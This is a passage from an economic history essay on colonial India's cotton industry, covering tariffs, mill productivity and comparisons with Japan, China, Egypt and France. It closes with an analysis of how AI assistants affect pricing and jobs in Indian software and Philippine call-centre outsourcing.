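| Nagar | A model of India, 1820–1940 | Trade explains 20% of the gap in weaving jobs in 1900 | Depends on the order and on a closed India adopting machines |

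None of these studies isolates the effect of political power. Both formal models assume competitive markets, in which no buyer can use guards or debt to hold prices down. They also measure the number of jobs rather than the weaver's share of the price, so a weaver whom the East India Company underpaid and forced to keep working would still count as employed.

Some effects of political power are counted under other causes. London's refusal to let India protect its industry counts as trade. British officials often raised the land tax, which Williamson includes among the pressures on farming. Company employees also bought Indian textiles to send their fortunes home, which kept exports higher than ordinary demand would have. By one estimate, net transfers from India to Britain peaked at about £1 million a year in 1784–92. Williamson thinks these transfers were too small to change the industry's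 course, since they were under 2% of British industrial output and probably about the same share of India's.

Nagar's hypothetical Indias also poorly represent a self-governing India, which would probably have chosen a tariff over a complete ban on trade. To measure what the Company's power cost weavers, a historian would need many years of the prices that the Company and its rivals paid for the same cloth, and its sale prices abroad. Johannes Mathias Ross's report gives the prices that rival buyers paid, but only for one district in one year.

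## The Bombay mills and the return of Indian tariffs

While British cloth took over much of the Indian market, Indian merchants were buying British textile machinery. Cowasji Davar, from Bombay's Parsi community, founded the city's first cotton mill in 1854. Most of the early mills in Bombay and Ahmedabad, a trading city to the north, date from the 1860s and 1870s. By 1910 India had 55% of the cotton spindles outside Europe, North America and Japan, and only Britain exported more yarn, according to *Trade disruption, industrialisation, and the setting sun of British colonial rule* (Bonfatti and Brey, 2020).

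The merchants did this with almost no tariff protection. They mainly spun coarse yarn, which suited the short fibres of Indian cotton, while Lancashire's mills concentrated on finer yarn. Indian mills drove coarse English yarn out of much of the Asian market.

### Who gained

A few merchant groups, mainly Parsis, Marwaris and Europeans, owned most of the mills. Nagar assumes that about half of the value the mills added to their cotton went to wages and the rest to capital. Mill workers earned more than farm labourers, but a room cost a few rupees a month in the city and a few rupees a year in a village. Between the wars Bombay's workers were organised well enough to defeat some wage cuts.

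These jobs were few compared with the number of spinners who had lost their work. By Nagar's figures, spinning and weaving mills employed about 162,000 workers in 1900 and 531,000 in 1940. The new jobs were also in different places from the lost ones. In 1939 Bombay Presidency, the province that contained both cities, had about 60% of India's mill jobs, although most other major provinces had more people. Bengal had a spinning mill as early as the 1830s, but the Calcutta mills did not start weaving their own yarn until after the First World War.

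Nagar infers that even if India had closed its borders, most provinces would have lost their spinning and some of their weaving to mills elsewhere in the country. A tariff could keep textile work in India but could not stop it from leaving Bengal or Bihar.

### Lancashire against the Indian duties

The government of India taxed imports for revenue, and by the 1870s the duty on British cloth was 5%. Lancashire's manufacturers complained that it protected the new Bombay mills. Indians saw the Tariff Act of 1875 as a surrender to Lancashire, according to Patel, and in western India they opened shops for Indian goods and vowed to wear Indian cloth. In 1879 the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, exempted coarse British cloth against the advice of most of his own council. In 1882 the government removed the cotton duties altogether.

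The government brought back import duties in 1894 because of a budget shortfall, but this time it also taxed Indian mills so that the duties would not protect them. From 1896 the rate was 3½% on both imported cloth and Indian mill cloth. If British cloth cost 100 at the port, it now sold for 103.5. An Indian mill could also charge 103.5, but it had to pay about 3.5 in tax and was left with 100, the same as under free trade. Handloom weavers did not pay the tax, so they gained a slight advantage over both British and Indian mills.

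Indian mills increased their yarn output sevenfold and their cloth output more than fourfold between 1880 and 1900, even though there was either no import duty on cotton or one largely offset by a tax on the mills. A duty of 3½ or 5% would have made little difference to that growth. London's control over the tariff mattered more because it ruled out the much higher duties that self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia had adopted.

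Indian opinion turned against free trade in these years. Dadabhai Naoroji said in 1876 that free trade with Britain was like a race between a starving invalid and a strong man on a horse, though he belonged to the Cobden Club, a free-trade society in London. M. G. Ranade, a judge and economist, wanted tariffs only until Indian industry had developed. After the 1894 act, Bal Gangadhar Tilak and other nationalists organised boycotts of British goods.

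### Tariff autonomy

The First World War weakened London's control of India's tariff. In 1917 the government of India raised the import duty on cloth to 7½% to help pay for the war and left the tax on Indian mill cloth at 3½%, so the mills had some protection for the first time since 1882. Indian nationalists expected something in return for India's part in the war. In 1919 a committee of the British parliament warned that nothing was more likely to damage relations between India and Britain than the belief that London ran India's tariff for the benefit of British trade. It proposed that Britain avoid interfering whenever the government of India and its legislature agreed.

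Britain accepted this as a convention in 1921 but kept its legal power to overrule India. The government of India still had to consult London before proposing a tariff, and some Indian historians argue that London therefore kept much of its control.

In 1922 an official commission recommended protecting selected infant industries. To qualify, an industry had to have natural advantages, need protection to develop, and eventually be able to compete without it. Five of the eleven members, all Indian, wanted a stronger commitment to protection. Cotton did not fit the infant label well, since Bombay had been running mills for almost seventy years. The economist Alfred Marshall, whom Nagar quotes, said that an industry with a quarter of a million workers "cannot be described as 'an infant'".

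The government dropped the tax on mill cloth in 1925, and from 1930 it raised the import duties steeply. The rates below are for cotton cloth and come from Arthi, Lampe and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberate Surrender?*

| Date | British cloth | Other foreign cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 1930 | 11% | 11% |
| April 1930 | 15% | 20% |
| September 1931 | 25% | 31¼% |
| August 1932 | 25% | 50% |
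| June 1933 | 25% | 75% |
| January 1934 | 25% | 50%, and a quota on Japanese cloth |

India aimed the higher rates at Japan, whose currency had begun to fall in December 1931. Japan responded by boycotting Indian raw cotton and opening negotiations. Under the agreement of January 1934, India lowered its duty to 50%, and the amount of cloth Japan could sell in India depended on how much Indian cotton it bought. India could now bargain over access to its market, which it could not do when Lancashire's cloth first arrived. But Japan could bargain too, by withholding its purchases of raw cotton, and its boycott hurt Indian growers.

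### How the market changed hands

Nagar's estimates, which rely on modelled handloom prices, show how producers divided the value of the cotton cloth sold in India.

| Year | Handlooms | Indian mills | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| 1900 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| 1920 | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| 1940 | 43% | 50% | 7% |

The mills' share tripled between 1900 and 1920, before the high duties. It rose another 22 percentage points by 1940, partly because of the duties. Nationalists also boycotted foreign cloth in the early 1930s, and the mills had more yarn to weave at home because they had lost most of their yarn sales in China.

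The market was also growing. Between 1920 and 1940 the mills' annual cloth output rose by about 2,250 million square yards, while net imports fell by about 830 million. Even if the mills had replaced every yard of lost imports, this would explain only 37% of their growth. But without the duties, imports might have grown with the market, so the duties could have contributed more than 37%.

### Did the duties hurt Lancashire?

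In an earlier study, the economist Susan Wolcott attributed 82% of the fall in Indian demand for British cotton textiles to the rise in the duty from 11% to 25%. She looked only at British goods, so she did not account for the higher duties on Britain's competitors.

Arthi and colleagues collected data on Indian imports of 114 types of goods from 42 countries between 1923 and 1938. They used differences in tariffs to estimate how readily Indian buyers switched between countries, and found an elasticity of about 3. With a duty of 25% on British cloth and 50% on Japanese cloth, British cloth becomes a sixth cheaper relative to Japanese cloth than it would be under equal duties. At an elasticity of 3, the ratio of British to Japanese sales then rises by about 73%:

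(1.25/1.50)^(−3) ≈ 1.73

They estimate that the quota restricted Japanese cloth as much as a further tariff of 66% would have done.

They then put these estimates into a model of the Indian economy and calculated what India would have imported if its tariffs had stayed at their 1923 levels. Because the estimates are imprecise, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times for each year with different elasticities. These are the average results for 1934.

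| Trade with India | Effect of the tariffs and quota |
|---|---|
| All imports | −12% |
| All British exports to India | +23% |
| British cotton cloth | +89% |
| All Japanese exports to India | −46% |
| Japanese cotton cloth | −68% |

The estimated British gain in cotton is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 394% in the middle 90% of the calculations. The model also has no separate Indian textile industry. Buyers choose between imports as a whole and a single product that represents everything made in India. Plain cloth from a Bombay mill was a much closer substitute for Lancashire's than this allows, so the model probably understates the sales Lancashire lost to Indian mills. The evidence that Japan lost and that Britain gained at Japan's expense is much stronger than the evidence that Lancashire gained overall.

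For the same reason, the study cannot show how many jobs the duties created in Indian mills. But it shows that India could set its own tariffs in the 1930s and still favour British exporters. At a conference in Ottawa in 1932, India agreed, somewhat reluctantly, to charge lower duties on many British goods than on foreign ones.

### The wartime interruption of trade

The First World War is a test of what protection could have done earlier. Between 1913 and 1917, imports from Britain fell by more than half in real terms as British factories turned to war production and shipping became scarce. An Indian newspaper argued that the longer the war lasted, the better for Indian industry, because foreign goods would flood back as soon as it ended.

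Bonfatti and Brey compare up to 235 districts by how strongly the fall in trade affected the industries each district had in 1911. Suppose steel imports fell by £20 for every steelworker in India. A district where 2% of the people made steel would have an exposure of £0.40 a head, and a district where 0.5% did would have an exposure of £0.10. Bonfatti and Brey then check whether the more exposed districts gained more industrial jobs.

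Districts more exposed to the wartime drop in British imports industrialised more. Bonfatti and Brey, in a later summary, attribute 29% of India's industrial job growth between 1911 and 1921 to the drop. The more exposed districts were still more industrial in 1926, 1936 and 1951, long after British goods had returned. This fits the infant-industry argument, under which firms that have learned to compete should survive when protection ends. Other evidence also suggests learning. Exposed districts gained Indian managers but not British ones, and machinery accidents rose during the war and then fell, as one would expect if new workers were learning to use the machines.

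The 29% is less certain than the difference between districts, because some of the extra workers in more exposed districts may have come from less exposed ones, which would make the gain for India as a whole smaller. The war also brought large government orders. The Tata steelworks, for example, received government support and was making 100,000 tons a year by 1916. From 1924, tariffs protected steel and later other industries, which could explain part of the lasting effect.

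Imports fell most in war-related goods such as steel, copper products and locomotives, so the results are better evidence about new industries than about cotton, which was already well established. Bonfatti and Brey say they cannot tell whether free trade made India worse off overall, because it helped people who bought cheap manufactured goods or sold crops abroad.

Districts that industrialised more because of the First World War also gave more support to the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, in the 1937 election. Mill owners had more to gain from a tariff than merchants who exported crops, and many mill owners gave the party money.

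### Was it colonial policy or low productivity?

Some historians, including Amiya Bagchi, argue that British rule held back Indian industry for decades. The government refused to set high tariffs, favoured British suppliers in its own purchases, and gave new industries little other help. Korea was also a colony, but its Japanese rulers promoted industry, and its industrial output grew by nearly 10% a year between 1910 and 1940. Roy argues instead that a shortage of capital and skilled labour held Indian industry back.

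Nagar thinks the main problem was low productivity in the mills. Indian workers tended fewer spindles and looms than workers abroad, so cheap labour did not make the cloth correspondingly cheap. Output per worker, calculated from Nagar's output figures, rose little after 1900.

| Year | Yarn per mill spinning worker, pounds | Cloth per mill weaver, square yards |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 2,300 | 13,800 |
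| 1900 | 4,300 | 19,000 |
| 1920 | 2,900 | 20,000 |
| 1940 | 3,500 | 22,400 |

Cloth per weaver rose by only 18% in forty years, while yarn per worker fell. Shorter working hours and finer yarn, which weighs less, probably explain part of that fall. Still, there is little sign that the duties of the 1930s made the mills much more efficient, while Japanese mills improved enormously in the same decades.

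Nagar blames workers for refusing to tend more machines, which seems too simple. When labour is cheap, owners have less reason to economise on it, and a worker can watch fewer spindles if the yarn keeps breaking. How a mill is organised also depends on its managers. Whatever the cause, a tariff would not have removed it, and might have let the mills put off dealing with it.

Spinning and weaving developed so differently that neither explanation fits both. Under the same government and open market, Indian mills had won most of the home market for yarn by 1900 and exported over 40% of what they spun. In cloth, they wove 551 million square yards that year, while India imported 2,118 million. Colonial tariff policy therefore did not stop Indians from building a large spinning industry, but it probably delayed mill weaving. Nagar, who generally plays down trade, agrees that it was important for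 factory weaving. Nobody has estimated how many years of delay a high tariff in the 1880s would have prevented. Such a tariff would have helped mill owners more than handloom weavers.

### Holding back the mills after 1947

Independent India kept out foreign cloth and then restricted its own mills to protect handlooms. The government refused most mills permission to add looms, reserved some kinds of cloth for handlooms, and gave small producers tax reductions, subsidies and cheap credit. The parliamentary Estimates Committee explained in 1962 that the official aim of supporting village industries was to create rural employment.

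The CIA memorandum *India's Cotton Textile Industry* (1971) describes the results. The mills had 191,000 looms in 1950 and 208,000 in 1970. They were allowed to add spindles, because small weavers needed yarn, and the number rose from 10.6 million to 17.7 million. The mills' share of cloth output fell from 73% in 1957 to 54% in 1970, while small producers roughly doubled their output. The memorandum counts handlooms and small power-loom workshops together, so its figures do not show how much of this growth went to handloom weavers.

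The policy preserved or created a great deal of work. In 1970 about 6 million people, half of them part-time, made 3,600 million metres of cloth in the small-scale sector, or 600 metres each. The mills made 4,205 million metres with about 900,000 workers, or roughly 4,700 metres each, and those workers also spun yarn. At the mills' rate, fewer than 800,000 workers could have made all the small producers' cloth. If the mills had been free to expand, they might have eliminated the textile work of millions of people. But people in the small-scale sector each produced so little cloth that there was little room for good pay.

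Much of the harm fell on consumers and exporters. Cloth output grew more slowly than the population in the 1960s, and the country's share of the world cotton textile market fell from 11.3% in 1948–50 to 4.2% in 1968. Fewer than a fifth of India's looms were automatic, compared with 70% in Pakistan and all of them in Hong Kong. Mills had little reason to modernise when they faced no imports and could not expand.

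The restrictions' effect on prices is harder to determine, because the government also controlled prices. From 1964 it required each mill to devote at least 40% of its output to specified kinds of cloth, generally cheap ones, and sell them at fixed prices. Between 1963 and 1968, raw cotton prices rose by 45% and mill wages by 48%, but cloth prices by only 17%. Many mills failed, and the government cut the quota to 25% in 1968. When cotton ran short in the winter of 1970–71, the price of uncontrolled cloth rose by 25 to 60% in four months. Mills then generally stopped making the cheap cloth, because the fine for missing the quota was smaller than the profit on better cloth. The loom limits made such cloth shortages worse by holding down mill output, but drought and restrictions on cotton imports also contributed.

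The limits on mills left an opening for workshops with a few power looms each, which the government counted as small producers. According to Scroll.in, these workshops emerged in a few towns and captured the market. NABARD, India's rural development bank, reports that power-loom owners took advantage of yarn and product reservations meant for handloom weavers. Mills that both spun and wove were supposed to supply half their yarn in hanks, the loose coils that handloom weavers use, but did not.

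A speaker told the Parliament of India in 1985 that the textile industry employed 7.5 million people on handlooms, 3.2 million on power looms outside the mills and 1.3 million in the mills. Handlooms still employed by far the most people almost four decades after independence, but the 3.2 million power-loom jobs show how incomplete the protection of handloom weavers was. To shelter them from machines, the government would have had to restrict power looms in small workshops as strictly as those in the mills.

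## Japan, China, Egypt and France facing the same machines

Nineteenth-century India faced machine competition, low tariffs and foreign rule at the same time, so Indian evidence alone can't show which of them held industry back. Japan and China also had low tariffs but governed themselves. Egypt's ruler built state factories behind a trade monopoly, then lost the monopoly under British pressure. In France, a war protected some regions from British yarn much more than others.

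### Japan's mills and technical books

Western powers forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and their treaties soon limited its import duties to about 5%. According to *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017), Japan could not impose protective tariffs until 1911 but was a net exporter of cotton yarn more than a decade earlier. In 1937 Japan supplied 37% of the world's cotton cloth exports, Britain 27% and India 3%.

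Japan's first cotton mill opened at Kagoshima in 1867, thirteen years after Cowasji Davar founded Bombay's first. The plan for it began with an English book on cotton spinning that belonged to the local lord, Shimazu Nariakira. Nobody could translate the book directly into Japanese, so a translator spent a year putting it into Dutch, which the lord's technical adviser could read.

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) argues that this kind of obstacle kept most of the world from industrialising. In 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for many of the machines, so translators had to agree on new ones. A government office called the Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in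 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message".

Translators put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 the total was 608. About three-quarters of those who translated such books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could paraphrase.

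To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of English manuals for each industry matched the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textiles scored high because British inventions were very useful to textile makers, and charcoal-making scored low. Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry that scored one standard deviation higher had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher. This pattern appeared in Japan only after 1890, when the books were available. Other poor regions did not show it on average, but regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a weaker version.

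The timing is good evidence against some other explanations. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and completed many of its reforms by 1875, but manufactures still made up only about a quarter of its exports in 1883, compared with around 60% by 1896. But the government did much more than translate books. It hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, founded an engineering college, and by 1890 had 91% of boys and 72% of girls enrolled in elementary school. A land tax introduced in 1873 helped pay for all this. Anything else that favoured textiles after 1890 could be mistaken for an effect of the translated books.

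The argument only partly fits India. Bombay's mill owners could hire managers who read English, which may help explain why they started earlier than the Japanese, but it cannot explain why Japan later overtook them.

Japanese mills also adapted what they bought. In a study cited by Juhász and colleagues, Serguey Braguinsky finds that in the 1890s mills with a college-educated engineer used more Indian and American cotton, mixed it differently and earned higher returns. Those returns may partly explain why the mills had engineers, since successful mills could better afford them. Trading companies such as Mitsui bought cotton and machinery abroad for the mills and sold their yarn in China, so a new mill did not need its own agents in Bombay or Shanghai.

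None of this protected Japan's hand spinners. Self-government helped Japan win a share of the industry that replaced them.

### Why Japan overtook India

Around 1910, Indian and Japanese mills were about equally unproductive. Gregory Clark, in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), calculated that one New England mill worker did as much work as nearly six in either country. Over the next twenty years, Japanese mills tripled the number of machines each worker tended, while the average in Indian mills did not change.

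| Machines per worker | India and Japan, about 1910 | India, early 1930s | Japan, early 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring spindles | about 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Power looms | under 2 | 2 | 6 |

Over about fifty years, output per worker in spinning a common type of yarn rose by 20 to 50% in India and by 400% in Japan. In Nagar's figures for all Indian yarn, the rise between 1880 and 1940 is 52%, close to the top of the Indian range. Japanese machines became almost twice as fast, which alone would have raised output per worker by less than 100%. Most of the remaining gain came from giving each worker more machines to run.

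Wolcott and Clark (1999), in *Why Nations Fail*, conclude that Bombay's managers did as well as they could on everything measurable, and that the problem was low worker effort. They compared the number of auxiliary workers in Indian mills with the minutes their tasks required, and estimated that these workers were idle about 80% of the time. That estimate may be too high, since waiting to deal with a stopped machine is part of the job. But even half that much idle time would have offset much of the advantage of low wages.

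Clark's 1987 article attributed differences in effort to local culture. That is hard to reconcile with Japan, where the number of machines per worker started at Indian levels and tripled in two decades. Pseudoerasmus instead points to bargaining power, drawing on Susan Wolcott's work on strikes. Bombay had at least eight general strikes between 1918 and 1938. The 1928 and 1929 strikes opposed plans to have fewer workers tend more machines, even though the mills offered higher wages to those who stayed. Japanese weavers tended 20 to 25 automatic looms each, but weavers at a large mill in Madras would accept only four to six, too few for the expensive looms to be profitable.

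About 80% of Indian mill workers were men, many of whom stayed in the trade for years and could return to their villages during a long strike. More than 80% of Japan's textile workers were unmarried young women. They came from distant districts, lived under guard in company dormitories and usually left when they married. The Japanese state also suppressed unions. An American visitor in 1900 described the mills as "grim prisons", so part of Japan's advantage came from treating its workers harshly.

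Gupta, in *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*, offers two other explanations: Indian workers may have been too badly fed to work harder, and managers may not have realised that better pay could bring more effort. The strikes against higher workloads at higher pay seem to be weak evidence against the second explanation, because those offers came with job cuts and workers who might be dismissed had good reason to refuse.

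Bombay's workers therefore had considerable bargaining power inside the mill, and they used it to protect jobs. In the formula from the first section, this raised *b*, their share of the gain. It could not raise *v*, what buyers would pay for the cloth, which fell as Japanese cloth became cheaper. Workers can bargain well with their employers while their region loses its customers.

A higher tariff in the 1920s would probably have done little about this. *Labour relations & textiles* (Pseudoerasmus 2017) reports Wolcott's estimate that if Indian mills had made all the cloth India imported between 1921 and 1938, the industry would have reached its actual 1938 size by 1927. By 1938, though, it would have been at most 8% larger than it was. Amiya Bagchi and Gupta think tariffs would have helped if India had used them early enough, and Wolcott's estimate cannot rule that out for the 1880s.

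### China's late start

Treaties also held China's tariffs to about 5%, and its government was formally sovereign. Yet China had no large modern cotton mill until about 1890, more than thirty years after Bombay's mills began spinning. Japan had much the same tariff, so low duties can't explain why China started later than Japan.

One reason was China's own government. Nagar writes that the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, blocked new technology in cotton spinning, silk reeling and railways because it feared losing power, but knows of none that India's colonial government blocked. Self-government therefore did not help mill owners when the government opposed mills.

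The Qing government also had little revenue. Juhász and colleagues calculate that in 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per head as China. Japan spent 11% of its budget on education in 1880, and China would have needed nearly 90% of its revenue to match that spending per head. Chinese readers had few technical books in 1870, and the number of these books did not grow by 1910 as it did in Japan.

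Mill building in China sped up after 1895, when a treaty that followed its defeat by Japan allowed foreigners to open factories in its ports. By 1910 Chinese mills produced 66 to 79% as much per unit of capital as British ones, while Japanese mills produced 96 to 98%. But by the early 1930s Japanese-owned mills in Shanghai had doubled the number of machines per worker with a mostly Chinese workforce. This is further evidence against a fixed local culture of low effort, and it suggests that managers mattered more than Wolcott and Clark allow.

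Clark and Feenstra (2003), in *Technology in the Great Divergence*, argue that by the late nineteenth century poor countries could buy the same equipment as rich ones but had difficulty using it efficiently. Juhász and colleagues argue that the difficulty came earlier, in learning what the machines were and how to run them. India fits Clark and Feenstra's account better because it had many mills but low output per worker. China before 1890 fits Juhász and colleagues' account better, although the Qing government's hostility would have kept mills out even if merchants had known how to run the machines.

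### Muhammad Ali's factories

Egypt built cotton mills several decades before India or Japan. Muhammad Ali governed it from 1805 to 1848, nominally for the Ottoman sultan but in practice almost independently. He made farmers sell their main crops to the state at low fixed prices, then resold them to exporters at a profit. The state was the cotton farmers' only buyer, much as the East India Company was for the weavers it had bound with advances. The profits helped pay for a large army and, from the late 1810s, cotton mills with European machines and technicians. The army was an important customer for the cloth.

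In 1838 Britain and the Ottoman Empire signed a trade convention that banned state monopolies throughout the empire and limited the charges on British imports to about 5%. Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, avoided applying it until Britain and its allies drove his army out of Syria in 1840. The settlement that followed limited his army to 18,000 men. His government therefore lost the trading profits that had supported the mills and many of the soldiers who wore their cloth. Most of the mills closed within about a decade.

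The mills had been in trouble before that. Egypt had no coal and little wood, so oxen turned many of the machines. The machines often broke down, and the state forced many people to work in the mills. The mills also used cotton that Egypt could have exported. Suppose the state paid farmers 50 for a bale that would sell for 100 in Europe, spent another 50 on turning it into cloth, and saved 130 by not importing the same cloth. The mill would appear to make a profit of 30, but the state would have been 20 better off exporting the cotton and buying the cloth.

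The 5% limit on duties is a weak explanation for the closure of Egypt's mills, because Japan built its industry under a similar limit. Losing the monopoly and most of the army probably did more harm. British pressure seems to have sped up the closure of mills that would have struggled anyway. Some might have survived with more time and better engines, but Egypt's fuel problem would have remained.

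The rest of the Ottoman Empire lost about as much of its cloth market as India did, without becoming a colony. Williamson estimates that net imports' share of its textile market rose by 59 to 86 percentage points during the nineteenth century. The share rose by only 15 points in Mexico, which was independent from 1821 and could set its own tariffs. Williamson attributes Mexico's result to its terms of trade, which improved only modestly, so that export industries drew fewer workers away from manufacturing. But India's terms of trade also improved little, and India lost far more of its market, so Mexico's control over its tariffs may have mattered too.

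### France during the Napoleonic Wars

France gives the clearest evidence that protection can help a new industry grow. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, against 18,000 in Britain. By the early 1800s machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London. Governments usually choose which industries to protect, so an industry that grows behind a tariff might have grown anyway. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) avoids much of this problem by studying a blockade that Napoleon imposed to weaken Britain, not to help French spinners.

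Britain and France went to war in 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. British merchants could no longer ship goods straight across the Channel, so they smuggled them through Gothenburg in Sweden, the North Sea island of Helgoland, Gibraltar and Malta. Smuggling was much easier in the south, because the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and Spain rebelled against French rule in 1808. Northern France, which had been closest to British suppliers, became one of the hardest places for them to reach.

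Juhász used a shipping newspaper, *Lloyd's List*, to find the routes in use before and during the war. She then calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres. The main equation compares 88 departments in 1803 and 1812:

S = α + δ + γ ln D + ε

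S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand inhabitants, and D is the distance from London by the cheapest route. The term α captures anything about a department that did not change, δ captures changes common to the whole French Empire, and ε is whatever remains. The estimate of γ is 33.1. If the distance to one department doubled while the distance to another stayed the same, the first would be expected to gain about 23 more spindles per thousand people:

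33.1 × ln 2 ≈ 23

The difference in protection between a department at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th predicts extra capacity about equal to the average department's total in 1812. Across the empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no similar new machines, did not shift towards the protected departments. This makes it less likely that the north was doing better in general.

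The effect also lasted. Each additional spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The published version of Juhász's paper (2018) finds that industry in these regions also produced more value per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

The comparison between regions does not show how much the blockade increased total French spinning. Some southern mills went bankrupt while northern mills expanded, so part of the north's lead came from losses in the south. Bonfatti and Brey's comparison of Indian districts during the First World War has a similar limitation.

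After the war, France continued to ban British cotton textiles until 1860, then charged duties of 20 to 30% (Pseudoerasmus 2016, *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*). In the late 1850s French spinners produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more, even though French wages were over a third lower. Protection helped France build a large cotton industry but did not bring its costs down to Britain's, and decades of it may have let mills put off modernising.

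Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would otherwise have moved into factory production so early. French cotton exports grew after the war, so at least some firms could sell abroad. In an interview for the AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász warned against applying the result directly to modern policy, because multinational firms can now move technology and skilled people much more easily.

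### Why these comparisons can't isolate one cause

| Place | Duties on British cotton goods | Government | Cotton mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0–5% for most of the nineteenth century | British | From 1854; a major yarn exporter by 1900 |
| Japan | About 5% for decades | Self-governing | From 1867; the leading cloth exporter by the mid-1930s |
| China | About 5% until the late 1920s | Formally sovereign | From about 1890; many foreign-owned |
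| Egypt | About 5% under the 1838 convention | Ottoman province, largely autonomous | From the late 1810s; mostly closed by about 1850 |
| France | A ban until 1860, then 20–30% | Self-governing | A large industry with higher costs than Britain's |

Any two of these places differed in more than one respect. Japan and India differed in who governed them, but also in schooling, state spending and who worked in the mills. China and Japan had similar tariffs but very different governments and tax revenues. France protected its market, but it also had long-standing textile industries and skilled mechanics, and it could recruit engineers from Britain.

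Japan also attracts attention because it succeeded. Siam, now Thailand, governed itself under a treaty tariff of only 3% and built no comparable cotton industry. Self-government would look less powerful if we considered all the self-governing countries with low tariffs instead of Japan alone. Little research goes beyond these well-known cases. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, by Juhász and Steinwender, describes the literature on the effects of nineteenth-century industrial policies as "thin, but growing".

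Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of spinning machinery until 1843. France and Egypt obtained machines despite the export ban, but Japan could buy them openly from the start. India's market opened to private British merchants in 1813, so even a self-governing India would have spent thirty years competing with machines it could not legally buy from Britain.

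## Indian software and Philippine call centres under AI

Official statistics cover India's and the Philippines' exports of office work far better than they covered nineteenth-century cloth. But contracts are private, so the public has little information about what clients pay for each task.

### What the two countries sell

India mainly sells software work, such as writing programs, maintaining old ones and running clients' computer networks. The Philippines mainly sells business process outsourcing (BPO), in which a company pays an outside firm, often abroad, to run work such as customer calls, payroll or insurance claims. The figures below are for about 2024. They come from AMRO, a regional economic research organisation, from NITI Aayog's *India’s Technology Services* (2026), a report by the Indian government's think tank, and from a World Bank study by Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025),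 *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | about $265 billion, including sales within India | $38 billion |
| Share of GDP | nearly 7% | 8.2% |
| Workers | more than 5 million | 1.8 million |
| Dependence on the United States | almost 60% of exports | nearly three-quarters of contact-centre clients |

The Philippine industry is also less varied. Contact centres, which answer customers by phone, chat and email, brought in 83% of its revenue and employed 89% of its workers in 2024, according to AMRO. This category includes some accounting and personnel work. The whole industry supplied about 64% of the country's service exports, and only remittances from Filipinos abroad brought in more foreign currency.

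### Paying for workers, hours or results

Outsourcing firms have traditionally charged a monthly fee per worker or an hourly rate. Under the newer model, the client pays for a result, such as a call handled or a claim processed. NITI Aayog describes a move from billable hours to results in India, and Ammachchi (2026) reports the same for the Philippines in *The Philippine Paradox*. Contact-centre clients also often require the firm to guarantee that costs will fall every year.

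Suppose a Filipino-owned firm in Manila answers 100,000 calls a month for an American retailer. Each agent handles 1,000 calls and costs the firm $1,200. The retailer pays $1,500 per agent, or $1.50 a call. An AI assistant then lets each agent handle 1,250 calls, so the firm needs 80 agents instead of 100.

If the retailer pays per agent, its bill drops from $150,000 to $120,000 and the firm's profit falls from $30,000 to $24,000, before the cost of the AI. If the retailer pays $1.50 per call, its bill stays the same and the firm's profit rises to $54,000. The retailer will probably demand a lower price when the contract is renewed, and whether the firm keeps the gain will depend on bargaining.

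The next table shows four things that could happen after the assistant arrives.

| Outcome | Price per call | Agents | Export revenue | Manila firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price stays the same | $1.50 | 80 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| The price falls and the retailer sends 30% more calls | $1.20 | 104 | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| A rival AI service offers to answer calls for $1.00 | $0.98 | 80 | $98,000 | $98,000 |
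| The retailer opens its own office in Manila | $1.06 | 80 | $106,000 | $0 |

Export revenue, employment, the price per task and local ownership can therefore move in different directions. In the third row, the most the retailer will pay (*v* in the bargaining formula) is $1.00, and the least the firm can accept (*c*) is $1,200 ÷ 1,250 = $0.96. Splitting the gain equally gives a price of $0.98. Without the assistant, *c* would still be $1.20 and the firm would lose the contract. The last row assumes that the retailer's office charges its parent company its costs plus 10%.

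### What AI can do

AI can complete some outsourced tasks alone and speed up others. Most of the examples below come from Bjurman Bergman and Wang, who interviewed people at 40 exporting firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The software example comes from a November 2026 report by Nasscom, India's technology industry association, as summarised in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

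| Work | What AI does |
|---|---|
| Password resets, balance enquiries, profile updates | Completes the request without an agent |
| Notes after a call | Writes the summary, saving 30 to 60 seconds per call |
| Medical billing | Turns patient records into standard codes |
| Training new agents | Runs practice calls, so recruits become proficient 20% faster |
| Software maintenance | Analyses and tests routine code |

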